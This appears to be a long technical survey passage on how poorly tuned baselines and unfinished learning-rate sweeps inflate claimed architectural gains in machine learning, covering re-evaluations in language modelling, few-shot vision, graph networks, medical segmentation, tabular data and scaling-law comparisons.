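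A badly set learning rate can raise the loss by about as much as many claimed architectural gains lower it. Chen and colleagues' small addition to a transformer lowered the loss by 0.014 at shared settings, and QK-Norm lowered it by 0.012 in the Tencent study. If the baseline's rate is wrong by a factor of 2, a useless change with a well-chosen rate could appear to lower the loss by nearly as much. A rate that is wrong by a factor of 4 raises the loss by as much as SwiGLU lowered it in the 2021 comparison (0.049), and by about as much as the whole difference between Wang and colleagues' two designs at equal computation (0.03 to 0.05).

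The increase in loss from missing the best rate by a factor of 2 is a rough estimate, because the formula's average error on the training runs was 0.25%, or about 0.008 for a loss near 3.4. The formula is also symmetric, so it predicts the same loss at twice the best rate as at half of it. In fine-tuning, a rate that is too high often does more damage than one that is too low. In one LoRA experiment in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), halving the planned rate raised the score by 1.67 points, while doubling it lowered the score by 5.82. On Lee and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model, a rate 3.2 times too low reduced LoRA's score by 2.9 points, and a rate 3.2 times too high reduced it by 7.1.

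### The value of a wide range of good rates

A method's inventor could reasonably object that comparing only the best results ignores how sensitive each method is to its learning rate. Few users can do twelve runs, so a method that works at almost any sensible rate may serve them better than one that has the same best result but works only in a narrow range. In *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity*, for example, LoRA's best rate at two of the higher ranks was just below a rate at which its results became much worse.

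A lead at one fixed learning rate doesn't show that a method works over a wider range of rates, because its range may lie elsewhere. PiSSA beats LoRA at low rates and loses to it at most high ones, so its range is largely shifted towards lower rates. To test for a wider range, researchers can count how many settings give good results. Lee and colleagues counted a setting as good if their 1-billion-parameter model reached 18.5% accuracy, about 90% of the maximum. Out of 36 combinations of rate and batch size, PiSSA had 11 good settings, MiLoRA had 9, plain LoRA had 8, and DoRA and Init[AB] had 7 each. PiSSA therefore had a modest advantage over LoRA, with a range wider by about one step of the sweep at each batch size, while DoRA had no advantage.

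At least one newer method seems to help at many learning rates. LoRA's product BA is a sum of r simple matrices, and Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *One Rate Is Not Enough*, found that some of these learn several times faster than others. Their method, AnLR-LoRA, slows the fast ones and speeds up slow ones that are moving in a consistent direction, keeping the average rate unchanged. They report that it improved on LoRA across a wide range of learning rates, so a single badly chosen rate is unlikely to explain its advantage.

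A method that is robust to one setting may not be robust to others. *Balanced LoRA* (2026) found its own method more stable at high learning rates than OLoRA and LoRA-GA. In He and colleagues' experiments, LoRA-GA handled a batch size of 256 better than plain LoRA, but its accuracy fell from 72.02% to 51.33% when they added dropout, which randomly switches off some inputs during training. The accuracy of most other methods hardly changed. Researchers who claim that their method is easier to tune should therefore name the settings and report the whole sweep for both their method and the baseline.

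### How to spot an unfinished sweep

A sweep has found a peak only if it includes worse results on both sides of the best one. Suppose that Lee and colleagues had stopped at a rate of 0.00036. LoRA's best score would have been 19.73%, at the highest rate tried, while PiSSA's would have been 20.68%, at a rate inside the range. PiSSA would have seemed 0.95 points better. But LoRA's score was still rising, and testing two higher rates would have reduced PiSSA's lead to 0.22 points.

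Even in careful work, the best learning rate can lie at the edge of the range tried. Wang and colleagues tried rates up to 0.01 for their smallest Qwen3.5 model, and 0.01 was best at three of the four computing budgets tested. Three of Qwen3.5's five results in the comparison come from the highest rate tried for that model size, while none of the OLMo3 results come from an edge. Qwen3.5 was already ahead at all five budgets, so a wider sweep would probably have increased its lead. The unfinished sweep would be a more serious problem if OLMo3, the losing design, had been at the edge instead.

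The gaps between rates also matter. If each rate is ten times the previous one, the true best can be a factor of 3.2 from the nearest value tried, which raises the loss by 0.032 for the 93-million-parameter model. With rates a factor of 4 apart, the increase is at most 0.011. Lee and colleagues' rates were a factor of 1.78 apart, and that spacing would limit the increase to about 0.002. A sensible plan is to search widely with large gaps and then add values around each method's best rate.

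### Carrying a rate from a narrow network to a wide one

Sweeping learning rates on a large model takes a lot of compute, so researchers often tune a small model and reuse its learning rate on the large one. The same rate may not suit both. In a neuron that adds up n weighted inputs, AdamW changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, in the direction that reduces the loss. These changes mostly push the neuron's output the same way, so the output changes by an amount proportional to n times the learning rate. Doubling the network's width at the same learning rate therefore doubles the change in output, which may be enough to make training unstable.

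Maximal update parametrization, or μP, is a set of rules that keeps these changes the same size at every width. With Adam or AdamW, it divides the learning rate for the weights between hidden layers by the ratio of the new width to the old. If 0.004 works best at a width of 256, the rule gives 0.0005 at a width of 2,048. Other rules cover the starting weights and the input and output layers. With all these rules in place, a learning rate found by sweeping a narrow network should also work for a wide one.

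Sweeping learning rates on narrower networks can save a lot of computation. Reducing the width by a factor of 8 cuts the parameters between hidden layers, and the computation they need, by a factor of 64. Testing twelve rates for each of two designs at full width takes 24 full-size runs. The same sweeps on the narrow networks, with the same number of tokens, take about as much computation as 0.4 of a full-size run. Training each design once at full size with its chosen rate brings the total to about 2.4 runs.

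These rules don't give two designs the same best rate, so each design still needs its own narrow sweep, and a new kind of layer may need its own version of the rules. The best rate also depends on more than width. On Lee and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model, LoRA's best rate was 5.6 times higher at rank 4 than at rank 256, and 3.1 times higher with 5,000 training examples than with 395,000.

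Wang and colleagues instead fitted a formula for the best rate to their sweeps of small models. For the Qwen3.5 design, its predictions differed from the best measured rates by 35% on average, an error that would typically raise the loss by only about 0.002. The formula was less accurate when they trained a 1-billion-parameter model for much longer than the models in the sweeps. It predicted a best rate of about 0.0008, but the best measured rate was 0.003, and using the predicted rate raised the loss by 0.024. They found the error because they also tried several higher rates at full size.

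## Re-implementations with tuned baselines: how often gains shrink

Many settings besides the learning rate can favour one design over another. Several research groups have re-implemented published methods and searched over many settings at once, for both the baselines and the newer designs. Their results usually resemble those for LoRA, where most of the claimed gains disappeared once the baseline was properly tuned. Most of these studies gave each design its own settings, unlike the shared-recipe studies by Narang, Zhao and their colleagues.

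### Recurrent language models

Before transformers, most language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. The standard design was the LSTM, from 1997. By 2017, several newer designs had better published scores than the LSTM. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) tested two of them, the recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS. The RHN updates its memory several times for each token. An automated search picked the NAS design from thousands of candidates.

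Melis and colleagues gave all three designs equal parameter counts and let an automatic tuner choose six or seven settings for each, such as the learning rate and the amount of dropout. One LSTM took about 1,500 trials. The table gives perplexities on Penn Treebank, a small standard text collection, with the best earlier LSTM of similar size in the first row:

| Design | Published result | Tuned, 24 million parameters |
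|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

Tuning helped all three designs, but it helped the oldest, the LSTM, the most and moved it from last to first. Another group working at the same time reached 57.3 with its own LSTM of the same size, so the improvement doesn't depend on one team's code.

Retraining with new seeds changed the perplexity by about 0.4, and Melis and colleagues consider a gap of 1.0 reliable. The LSTM's lead over the RHN is well above that. Its lead over NAS is less certain, because Melis and colleagues tried LSTMs with one, two and four layers but NAS with only one. The one-layer LSTM scored 59.5, practically the same as NAS. On a second dataset, WikiText-2, the one-layer LSTM beat NAS by 3.9 points. The automated search had chosen NAS for its results on Penn Treebank, which may explain why it did worse on WikiText-2.

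Settings tuned on one dataset can also transfer badly to another. On WikiText-2, an LSTM with settings tuned on Penn Treebank had a perplexity of 76.3, while one tuned on WikiText-2 itself had 65.9. That difference is larger than any gap between the best versions of the three designs. Earlier papers had routinely reused settings in this way.

### Image classification with few examples

Some methods aim to train image classifiers from very few pictures, often about 50 per class. They change the network's filters, its connections or the loss. *Tune It or Don't Use It* (Brigato, Barz and colleagues, 2021) re-tested eight such methods against a baseline of a standard network with the standard loss. The six datasets included satellite images, skin lesions and medieval handwriting. The study gave every method 100 to 250 tuning trials per dataset and trained each final configuration with ten seeds.

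The tuned baseline averaged 67.9% and beat seven of the eight methods. Only Harmonic Networks, which build their filters from fixed wave patterns, did better, with 68.7%. Three of the original papers had used the same network and a similar amount of data, so Brigato and colleagues could compare baselines directly. The leads below follow from their figures:

| Method | Published baseline | Tuned baseline | Published lead | Lead after tuning |
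|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Hybrid Networks | 46.5% | 58.2% | About 8 points | −4.0 |
| Harmonic Networks | 52.2% | 58.2% | About 6 points | −1.7 |
| Full Convolution | 26.4% | 45.0% | About 5 points | −8.4 |

Most of the change came from the baselines. The rebuilt versions of the first two methods scored within about 2 points of their published results, and the third scored 5 points higher.

Weight decay seems to explain much of this. Researchers usually set it to 0.0001 or less, a habit from large datasets, but the best values here were between 0.0004 and 0.018. *Image Classification with Small Datasets*, a follow-up from 2022, also tested the baseline with default settings. It scored 57.7%, about 13 points below the tuned version and lower than every specialised method. A paper that used the defaults would therefore have reported a gain for any of these methods.

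The comparison wasn't perfectly neutral. Brigato and colleagues chose the training length from early experiments with the baseline, which may have favored the baseline over the other methods. They also couldn't work out one method's loss functions from the published description, so they tested its network without them.

### Graph networks

A graph is a set of nodes with links between them, such as papers linked by citations. In a classic graph network, each node repeatedly combines its own list of numbers with those of its neighbours. Graph transformers let any two nodes exchange information directly, and their inventors often reported large gains over classic networks.

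In *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines*, Luo, Shi and Wu (2024) tuned three classic graph neural network designs on 18 datasets, with 2,160 possible combinations of settings for each design. They retrained the graph transformers over the same options. After tuning, classic networks ranked first on 17 of the 18 datasets.

On eight of the datasets, the best graph transformer led the best classic network by an average of 1.6 points in earlier published scores. Tuning raised the best classic score by 2.1 points and the best transformer score by only 0.15. This put the classic networks 0.4 points ahead, which is within the usual spread between seeds on several of the datasets. The transformers' claimed advantage disappeared, but the results are only weak evidence that classic networks are better.

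What Luo and colleagues call tuning also included changes to the architecture. A layer of the best-known classic design, the GCN, computes

h′ᵥ = σ(Σ hᵤW / √(dᵤdᵥ))

where hᵤ is the list of numbers for node u, W is a matrix of weights, dᵤ is the node's number of neighbours plus one, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The sum covers node v and its neighbours. One of the options adds a shortcut, hᵥWᵣ, inside the brackets. If the layer's input and output have equal width, the new matrix Wᵣ doubles its weights. The search could also add normalization and up to ten layers. The study therefore shows that graph transformers don't beat classic networks with modern components, but not that the original GCN was equally good all along.

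Other researchers have adopted these stronger baselines. *An end-to-end attention-based approach for learning on graphs* (2024) adds shortcuts and normalization to all six of its classic baselines and reports substantial improvements. *Can Classic GNNs Be Strong Baselines for Graph-level Tasks?* (2025) extends the approach to classifying whole graphs. *GraphBench* (2025), a benchmark, takes some of its baseline settings from the strengthened models.

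The benefit of tuning varies greatly with the data. In *Introduction to Graph Neural Networks for Machine Learning Engineers* (2024), tuning raised the GCN's accuracy by about 23 points on graphs where neighbours usually belong to different classes and most nodes have labels. It made little difference on the easiest and hardest tasks.

### Medical scans

In 3D medical segmentation, a network labels every point of a scan, for example as tumour or healthy tissue. The Dice score measures how well the predicted and true regions match. It is twice the size of their overlap divided by the sum of their sizes. The standard design is a convolutional network called U-Net. The program nnU-Net, first released in 2018, configures it automatically for each dataset.

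Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024) compared 19 configurations of newer and older methods on six datasets in *nnU-Net Revisited*. They used each method's own automatic configuration or the nearest published settings, without running a search, and lowered the learning rate if training failed. All four transformer designs they ran inside nnU-Net had average scores 0.9 to 3.7 points below the original nnU-Net's. However, two of the four beat it on ACDC, a heart-scan dataset they rate among the three best for such comparisons.

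Isensee and colleagues' most informative experiment was an ablation of U-Mamba, which adds a newer kind of layer called Mamba to a U-Net. One version scored 0.28 points higher on average than the original nnU-Net. But U-Mamba's convolutional layers also have shortcuts that the original nnU-Net lacks. When they removed the Mamba layers and kept the shortcuts, the average rose by another 0.02 points, so the whole gain came from the shortcuts.

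One newer design, MedNeXt, kept its advantage. This convolutional network, which borrows ideas from transformers, averaged 88.1%, compared with 87.6% for an enlarged nnU-Net that took about as long to train (68 hours against 66). But the enlarged nnU-Net was slightly ahead on two of the most informative datasets, and part of MedNeXt's lead came from the resolution at which it processed the scans.

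Isensee and colleagues develop nnU-Net, so independent results are useful. In *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025), nnU-Net beat three transformer designs on each of five tasks, by at least 1.5 points. *A Unified Benchmark of Deep Learning Models* (2026) trained convolutional, transformer and Mamba-type networks with identical procedures and found them all accurate, with the convolutional ones offering a good balance between accuracy and computing requirements. However, it used brain-tumour scans from BraTS, and in the 2024 study an earlier BraTS dataset hardly separated good methods from weak ones. *MedNeXt-v2* (2025) followed another of Isensee and colleagues' recommendations by choosing its design on four datasets and testing it on six others.

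### Nineteen ways to combine several kinds of data

Multimodal networks combine different kinds of data, such as a chest X-ray, laboratory results and a heart trace from the same patient. In *Fusion or Confusion?*, Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025) re-implemented 19 of these methods and tested them on nine datasets with up to 23 kinds of data. Their baseline, SimBaMM, processes each kind separately, then passes the results through an ordinary transformer.

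They used a margin of one percentage point and estimated, for each method, the probability that a lead beyond that margin was the most likely outcome on a new dataset. Coupled Mamba had the highest probability against the simpler version of SimBaMM, at 30%. Its estimated average lead was 0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 2.1, and on one dataset it took over 20 times as long to train. With a margin of half a point, the probability rises to 64%, so a small real advantage is quite possible. The baseline isn't especially strong either, since it was about as likely to lose as to win against a network that used only the best single kind of data.

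Rheude and colleagues tuned SimBaMM with 500 runs, then used its best settings as the starting point for the other methods, which each got 100 further runs. This may have favored SimBaMM, because network sizes chosen to suit it may not suit the other methods. They acknowledge this possible bias but argue that giving every method its original procedure would bring back the differences the study was meant to remove. As a check, they tuned one method, AUG, over a much wider range without starting from SimBaMM's settings, and their conclusions didn't change.

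That check covers one method on one dataset, and AUG was among the weakest of the 19 overall. A separate search for Coupled Mamba would be more convincing, because a modest improvement could take its lead past one point. The study also used some methods beyond their original purpose. One that multiplies its inputs together did no better than guessing when given 23 kinds of data.

Rheude and colleagues found another cause of inflated scores in the official code of two methods, DGL and ARL. The fault was in the testing, so tuning would not have revealed it. On a dataset of actors expressing emotions, the same speakers appeared in the training and test data, and the code used test scores to decide which saved version of the network to keep. With separate speakers and a validation set, DGL's score fell from 77.5% to 67.3% and ARL's from 76.6% to 65.9%. SimBaMM scored 67.2% on this dataset.

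### The Well

The Well is a collection of physics simulations, from fluid flows to exploding stars, used to train neural networks to predict the next state of a system. The paper introducing it reported results for four baseline networks as examples, with little or no tuning and at most 12 hours of training each. Later papers treated these results as serious baselines.

In *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026) retuned one of the four baselines, a Fourier neural operator, which splits its input into waves of different lengths and learns how to change the longer ones. They tried tens of configurations per dataset under the same 12-hour limit. Their models also had a harder task, since they received only the current state of the system, while the published baselines received up to four states.

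After tuning, this network had a lower error than both of its published versions on 15 of 17 tasks. On the median task, its error was 4.3 times lower than that of the better published version. On a simulation of a heavy fluid sinking into a lighter one, tuning reduced the error more than 75-fold, to 0.13, but mostly because the baseline had failed. A model that always predicts the average has an error of 1, and the published networks all had errors above 10.

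Each final result comes from one seed, so the smallest improvements may be noise, but variation between seeds is unlikely to explain a fourfold change. On one dataset, training for 36 hours instead of 12 cut the error by a further factor of 4.7. The tuned network also beat all four published baselines on ten tasks. Pincha and colleagues rightly warn against concluding that its architecture is better, because nobody has retuned the two convolutional baselines in the same way.

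### Tables of data: trees against neural networks

Re-evaluations sometimes reach different results. For data in tables, such as customer records, the main alternative to neural networks is boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts examples by a series of simple questions, and boosting combines many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it.

*Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared tree-based models with neural networks on 45 datasets, using about 400 random hyperparameter settings per model and dataset. The tree-based models did better at every search budget. *Tabular Data* (Zabërgja, Kadra and Grabocka, 2024) used 68 datasets and up to 100 trials per method, with an algorithm that picked each new setting based on earlier results. The best neural networks had slightly better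 average ranks than boosted trees, but the difference was not significant.

Zabërgja and colleagues blame such disagreements on experimental procedure, especially too little tuning of the neural networks. They criticise a 2023 study for trying at most 30 random configurations and for not refitting, which means training the chosen configuration again on the combined training and validation data. In their own procedure, refitting gave the final model 12.5% more examples than the models in the search. Refitting may well change a close ranking, but the studies also differ in their datasets and search methods, so comparing them can't show how much refitting matters. Too little tuning can't easily explain the 2022 result, because that study ran more trials than theirs.

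The choice of datasets may matter more. Grinsztajn and colleagues removed datasets that were too easy and limited most training sets to 10,000 examples. They also point out that the benchmark Zabërgja and colleagues later used contains image data, which could favour neural networks.

Grinsztajn and colleagues also tested why trees might have a real advantage over neural networks. When they smoothed out irregularities in the training targets, the trees' accuracy fell markedly while the networks' barely changed. This suggests that the networks had been missing irregular patterns that the trees could learn. That explanation doesn't depend on how well the networks were tuned.

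The dispute has since moved on to foundation models, which learn from many tables in advance and then make predictions for a new one without further training. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) describes TabArena, a regularly updated benchmark of 51 datasets that compares these models with trees and ordinary neural networks on identical data splits. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that its own model improves on the best previous performance on this benchmark. The improvement can't be attributed to architecture alone, because the pretraining differs too. *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) rates models on TabArena against baselines with default settings, so a high rating in that paper doesn't imply that a model beats tuned trees.

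### What counted as architecture in 10,000 experiments

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* seems at first to contradict most of these studies, because it attributes 94% of the variation in scores across AI agents' experiments to architecture. The agents built networks to detect collisions in dashcam videos. Each network combined a frozen feature extractor, already trained by other researchers, with a smaller encoder that the agents trained on its output. "Architecture" meant the pairing of extractor and encoder, and the analysis covered 12 pairings.

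The 94% is the variation between the pairings' average scores as a share of all variation. If two pairings have equal numbers of runs, average 0.5 and 0.9, and each have a standard deviation of 0.05 across their runs, the variance between pairings is 0.2², or 0.04, and the variance within them is 0.0025. The pairing then accounts for 94% of the variation. If the averages were 0.88 and 0.90, it would account for only 4%. The share therefore depends on how different the designs are, and including one very poor option can make architecture look like the only thing that matters.

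The best extractor was pretrained on video and most of the others on still images, so the comparison counted differences in pretraining data as differences in architecture. It also counted differences in size this way. The smaller version of one image extractor had a best score of 0.556, and the larger version had a best score of 0.824.

The 94% comes from 838 runs that the agents completed after their human supervisors had fixed several bugs, and these runs were spread unevenly over the pairings. The share fell to 50% when the analysis used ten runs from each of 11 pairings. It was 75% on a second collision dataset, but that dataset had only 31 runs. The reported test statistics imply that the analysis fitted about 17 separate differences to those 31 runs, in which case random scores would give a share of about 55%.

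The re-evaluations rarely involved a change as large as switching to a feature extractor trained on different data, so these results don't contradict them.

### How much remained

The table collects the re-evaluations that have figures from before and after. The leads are those of the newer designs over their baselines.

| Study | Search | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melis and colleagues: RHN and NAS | About 1,500 trials for one model | Ahead by 3.6 and 5.0 (perplexity) | Behind by 3.9 and 1.4 |
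| Brigato and colleagues: three image methods | 100 to 250 trials per dataset | Ahead by about 5 to 8 points | Behind by 1.7 to 8.4 points |
| Luo and colleagues: graph transformers, eight datasets | Options for up to 2,160 combinations | Ahead by 1.6 points | Behind by 0.4 points |
| Isensee and colleagues: U-Mamba | None; automatic settings | Ahead by 0.28 points | Behind by 0.02 points |
| Rheude and colleagues: DGL and ARL, one dataset | 500 runs for the baseline, 100 more per method | Scores of 77.5% and 76.6% | 67.3% and 65.9%; baseline 67.2% |
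| Pincha and colleagues: baseline only | Tens of configurations per dataset | Published error | 4.3 times lower in the median task |

This table does not show that nearly all architectural gains are false. Researchers tend to do such laborious studies in fields where they already suspect weak baselines, and a study that confirmed every published gain would attract less attention. The studies also define success differently. Brigato and colleagues compared average accuracy, while Rheude and colleagues required a lead of more than one point. The table also leaves out gains that persisted, such as MedNeXt's and the small average lead of Harmonic Networks.

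A re-implementation can also be faulty or unsuited to the method. Isensee and colleagues ran the transformer SwinUNETR in two software frameworks. On kidney-tumour scans it scored 81.3% in the first and 52.8% in the second, even though the second version started from pretrained weights. A researcher who had used only the second framework could easily have blamed the architecture for the low score.

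It is useful to check whether a rebuilt method reaches its published score. On Penn Treebank, Melis and colleagues' RHN did better than the original with fewer than half the parameters, so their version was clearly not a poor copy. On a third dataset, of Wikipedia characters, their RHN and LSTM tied at 1.30 bits per character (lower is better), while the original RHN had reached 1.27 with the same number of parameters. Their models had trained for only about a tenth as long as the original, so the tie doesn't show that the RHN has no advantage after full training.

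## Tests across model sizes and reports from large laboratories

Most of the comparisons so far used models of one size. A design that performs better at that size may perform worse at another, because its benefit can fade as models grow or appear only with longer training. Few teams can afford to train a very large model several times, with and without a new layer, so researchers train both designs at smaller sizes and study how the difference between them changes with size.

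### Comparing curves instead of points

A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as a model gets more parameters and more training data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use the standard form:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and researchers fit the values of the other letters to their results. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and its data become, because no model can predict text perfectly.

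Training takes about 6ND FLOPs, so at a fixed amount of compute a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. At the best balance, moving a little compute from parameters to data changes nothing, which requires aA/N^a = bB/D^b. The two terms then shrink together, and the lowest loss for C FLOPs is

L = E + k × C^(−ab/(a + b))

where k is another constant. If a and b are both 0.3, ten times as much compute removes 29% of the loss above E.

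Two such curves show whether the gap between designs widens or narrows with scale, which a single pair of models can't. They also show how much extra compute the baseline would need to match the other design.

The curves are reliable only near the measurements. These two invented formulas agree to within 0.003 over the first tenfold increase in compute:

| Compute, relative to the smallest run | 1.7 + 1.3 × C^(−0.10) | 2.0 + C^(−0.135) |
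|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| 10 | 2.733 | 2.733 |
| 100 | 2.520 | 2.537 |
| 10,000 | 2.218 | 2.288 |

A team with data from only the first two rows couldn't tell which formula was right, yet the formulas differ by 0.07 at the largest scale. Lourie and colleagues found the same problem in real data, where independent estimates from models with 4 to 34 million parameters agreed near those sizes but gave widely varying values for the irreducible loss.

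### How much tuning small models need

Earlier researchers had found scaling laws unreliable for models with fewer than about 100 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues blame poor tuning. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, using different numbers of configurations at each size, and checked the predictions on models with up to 268 million:

| Configurations per size | Result |
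|---|---|
| 4 | No visible law |
| 16 | Too much noise to estimate a law |
| 64 | A clear law, but weak predictions |
| 256 | An accurate law |

Other choices mattered less. All six ways of counting parameters gave a reasonable law. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training made the predictions much more precise, but a recognizable law appeared even without it.

Smaller models need more tries because fewer of their configurations work well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 28% chance of including such a configuration at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger. The smaller model needs 16 tries to reach 73%.

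A search that comes within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss is not precise enough for comparing architectures. If a token averages four characters, that gap is about 0.28 nats per token, far more than most claimed gains. With more tries, the expected error falls in proportion to M^(−2/γ), where M is the number of tries and γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, roughly how many independent settings matter near the optimum. Going from 16 tries to 256 reduces the expected error by a factor of 4 if γ is 4, and by a factor of 256 if γ is 1. Lourie and colleagues found that γ fell towards 1 as models grew.

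Small models take so little compute to train that researchers can run hundreds of trials. If training data grows in proportion to parameters, training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training 64 models with 134 million or 65,536 models with 4 million. Testing only four learning rates for each of two tiny models therefore saves very little compute, and the result may mostly reflect which design happened to get suitable settings.

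### Where to put the normalization layers

Lourie and colleagues tried their approach on the question of whether transformers should use Pre-Norm or Post-Norm, which had taken the field nearly three years to settle. They trained both designs at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, using 384 configurations of Pre-Norm and 1,151 of Post-Norm across the three sizes. By their calculation, all of this training took less compute than five runs of a one-billion-parameter model.

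Pre-Norm had the better curve of loss against model size over the sizes tested, and it was easier to tune. As the models grew, the Pre-Norm runs clustered near the best loss, while many Post-Norm runs still ended with a clearly worse one.

Beyond 134 million parameters, whether Pre-Norm or Post-Norm is better depends on what is assumed about irreducible loss. If each design has its own value, the fitted curves cross and Post-Norm eventually does better, but if both share one value, Pre-Norm stays ahead. Lourie and colleagues choose Pre-Norm because it did better where they had data and because a design is of little use if nobody can find good settings for it. This is sensible practical advice, but they knew the accepted answer in advance. More tuning might also improve their Post-Norm curve, even though Post-Norm had already had three times as many runs as Pre-Norm.

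They compare designs by loss because they expect models trained on the same data to have equal abilities if their losses are equal. On the few tasks they checked, Pre-Norm and Post-Norm models followed the same trend. Sigmoid attention and transparent attention seemed to be exceptions in the shared-recipe studies, so a new design still needs its own check.

### ArchSpace's five budgets

Wang and colleagues built ArchSpace around comparisons across compute budgets. Researchers train a new design at five budgets, from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs, and compare its loss curve with the baseline's. In the fuller versions, they train four to six model sizes at each budget and plot the lowest loss. The smaller models get more tokens so that all the models at a given budget use the same compute.

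The three levels of tuning differ greatly in cost. These totals follow from the budgets:

| Level of tuning | Runs | Total FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse the baseline's settings | 5 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Search for the best model size | 20 to 30 | 5.8 to 8.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Also try 16 pairs of learning rate and batch size | 320 to 480 | 0.9 to 1.4 × 10²² |

The largest budget accounts for about 70% of the compute at every level, so the four smaller ones add a trend at modest cost.

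Wang and colleagues then tested their fitted laws on four models trained with two to ten times the largest budget. Every prediction was within 0.5% of the measured loss, but the errors had opposite signs for the two designs. The prediction was 0.008 too high for the largest Qwen3.5 model and 0.012 too low for the largest OLMo3 model. Errors like these would shift the predicted gap between the two designs by 0.020. That is less than the lead of 0.03 to 0.05 that Qwen3.5 had at the smaller budgets, but it could hide many smaller gains.

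In a second phase, Wang and colleagues therefore trained models with 1 billion parameters on about 150 billion tokens, followed by 10 billion tokens of longer texts. Runs with lower learning rates had lower loss while the rate was constant, but after the rate had decayed, a run with a higher rate, 0.003, had the lowest loss.

All of these runs used the Qwen3.5 design, so they don't show the ranking of two architectures reversing. But two architectures often have different best learning rates, and when they do, their ranking could reverse in the same way.

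### Tasks that isolate one skill

Allen-Zhu also wants experiments that need little compute, but distrusts small tests on ordinary text because the text mixes many skills and seed noise hides most differences between designs. Allen-Zhu instead trains small models on artificial data that requires one skill at a time. The five tasks cover depth of reasoning, breadth of reasoning, storing facts, using stored facts and nested grammar.

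The depth task gives a list of links in random order, such as D→B, C→A, B→C and A→D, and asks which item comes a certain number of steps after another. Starting from C, the answer is D after two steps and B after three. The model must answer without writing out the steps. A program can generate unlimited examples of any difficulty. The gap between two designs' scores can be as large as 90% versus 5%.

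Allen-Zhu used these tasks to study Canon layers, which let each token draw directly on the three tokens before it:

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀hₜ + w₁hₜ₋₁ + w₂hₜ₋₂ + w₃hₜ₋₃

Here hₜ is the list of numbers for token t, and each w holds one learned weight for every number in the list. Without such a layer, a transformer has to use attention even to pass information to the next token.

An ordinary 12-layer transformer trained on chains of up to eight steps scored almost zero on four-step chains. With Canon layers, which added only about 0.5% to the parameter count, it scored over 50% on eight-step chains. Both designs trained on the same data for the same number of steps, and Allen-Zhu reported the best result from several learning rates, so neither size nor a badly chosen learning rate is likely to explain the difference.

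The breadth task asks for everything that an item depends on in a network of links. It shows how the difficulty of a test can affect an apparent trend with size:

| Model | 70 items, without → with Canon | 110 items, without → with Canon |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, width 512 | 42% → 84% | 12% → 26% |
| 8 layers, width 768 | 64% → 88% | 10% → 45% |
| 12 layers, width 512 | 89% → 90% | 40% → 54% |
| 12 layers, width 768 | 92% → 92% | 53% → 65% |

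With 70 items, the benefit of Canon layers falls from 42 points to zero as the model grows, because the larger models can nearly solve the task without them. With 110 items, every model gains at least 12 points. A researcher who used only the easier, 70-item version might conclude that Canon layers don't help larger models.

The results only partly carry over to real text. Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Canon layers made a transformer with no information about word order perform as well as one that had it. They also made a simple design that compresses earlier text into a fixed-size memory perform as well as Mamba2, a more elaborate design. Mamba2 already contains a layer that mixes neighbouring tokens, and without that layer it performed only as well as the simple design. Much of Mamba2's advantage therefore came from this small component rather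 than its more elaborate memory.

The gain in reasoning depth is harder to confirm, because every model in the real-text experiment failed questions that needed just two steps. Allen-Zhu reports that Canon layers clearly improved transformers in larger runs, with 1 to 8 billion parameters and 1 to 2 trillion tokens, but describes these results as preliminary. In an unoptimized program, a full set of Canon layers also slowed the two halves of a training step by 12% and 14%, so a baseline given equal time could complete more training steps.

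### Gated attention at Qwen

Large laboratories can test designs at scales that few universities can afford. One example comes from Qwen, the language-model team at Alibaba. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate to the output of attention:

Y′ = Y × σ(XW)

Y is the attention output, X is the layer's input, W is a learned matrix, and σ is the sigmoid function. The gate multiplies each number in the output by a value between 0 and 1, so it can suppress information irrelevant to a token.

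Qiu and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, all with the same learning-rate schedule. The gate they tested adds parameters, so they also enlarged the baseline in three ways.

| Version | Added parameters | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 6.026 | 58.8% |
| More key and value heads | 50 million | 5.979 | 59.8% |
| More query heads | 201 million | 5.953 | 58.5% |
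| Four more experts | 400 million | 5.964 | 58.8% |
| Gate for every number | 201 million | 5.761 | 60.8% |
| One gate per head | 1.6 million | 5.792 | 60.1% |

Extra size doesn't explain the gain from gating. The best of the larger baselines lowered perplexity by 0.07, while a gate with the same number of added parameters lowered it by 0.27 and a gate with under 1% as many lowered it by 0.23.

When Qiu and colleagues added a gate to ordinary transformers with 1.7 billion parameters, they narrowed other layers to keep the total size equal. They mostly used settings optimized for the baseline, which should put the gated model at a disadvantage.

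| Layers | Tokens | Highest learning rate | Baseline perplexity | Perplexity with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 400 billion | 0.0040 | 7.499 | 7.404 |
| 28 | 3.5 trillion | 0.0045 | 6.180 | 6.130 |
| 48 | 400 billion | 0.0040 | 7.421 | 7.288 |
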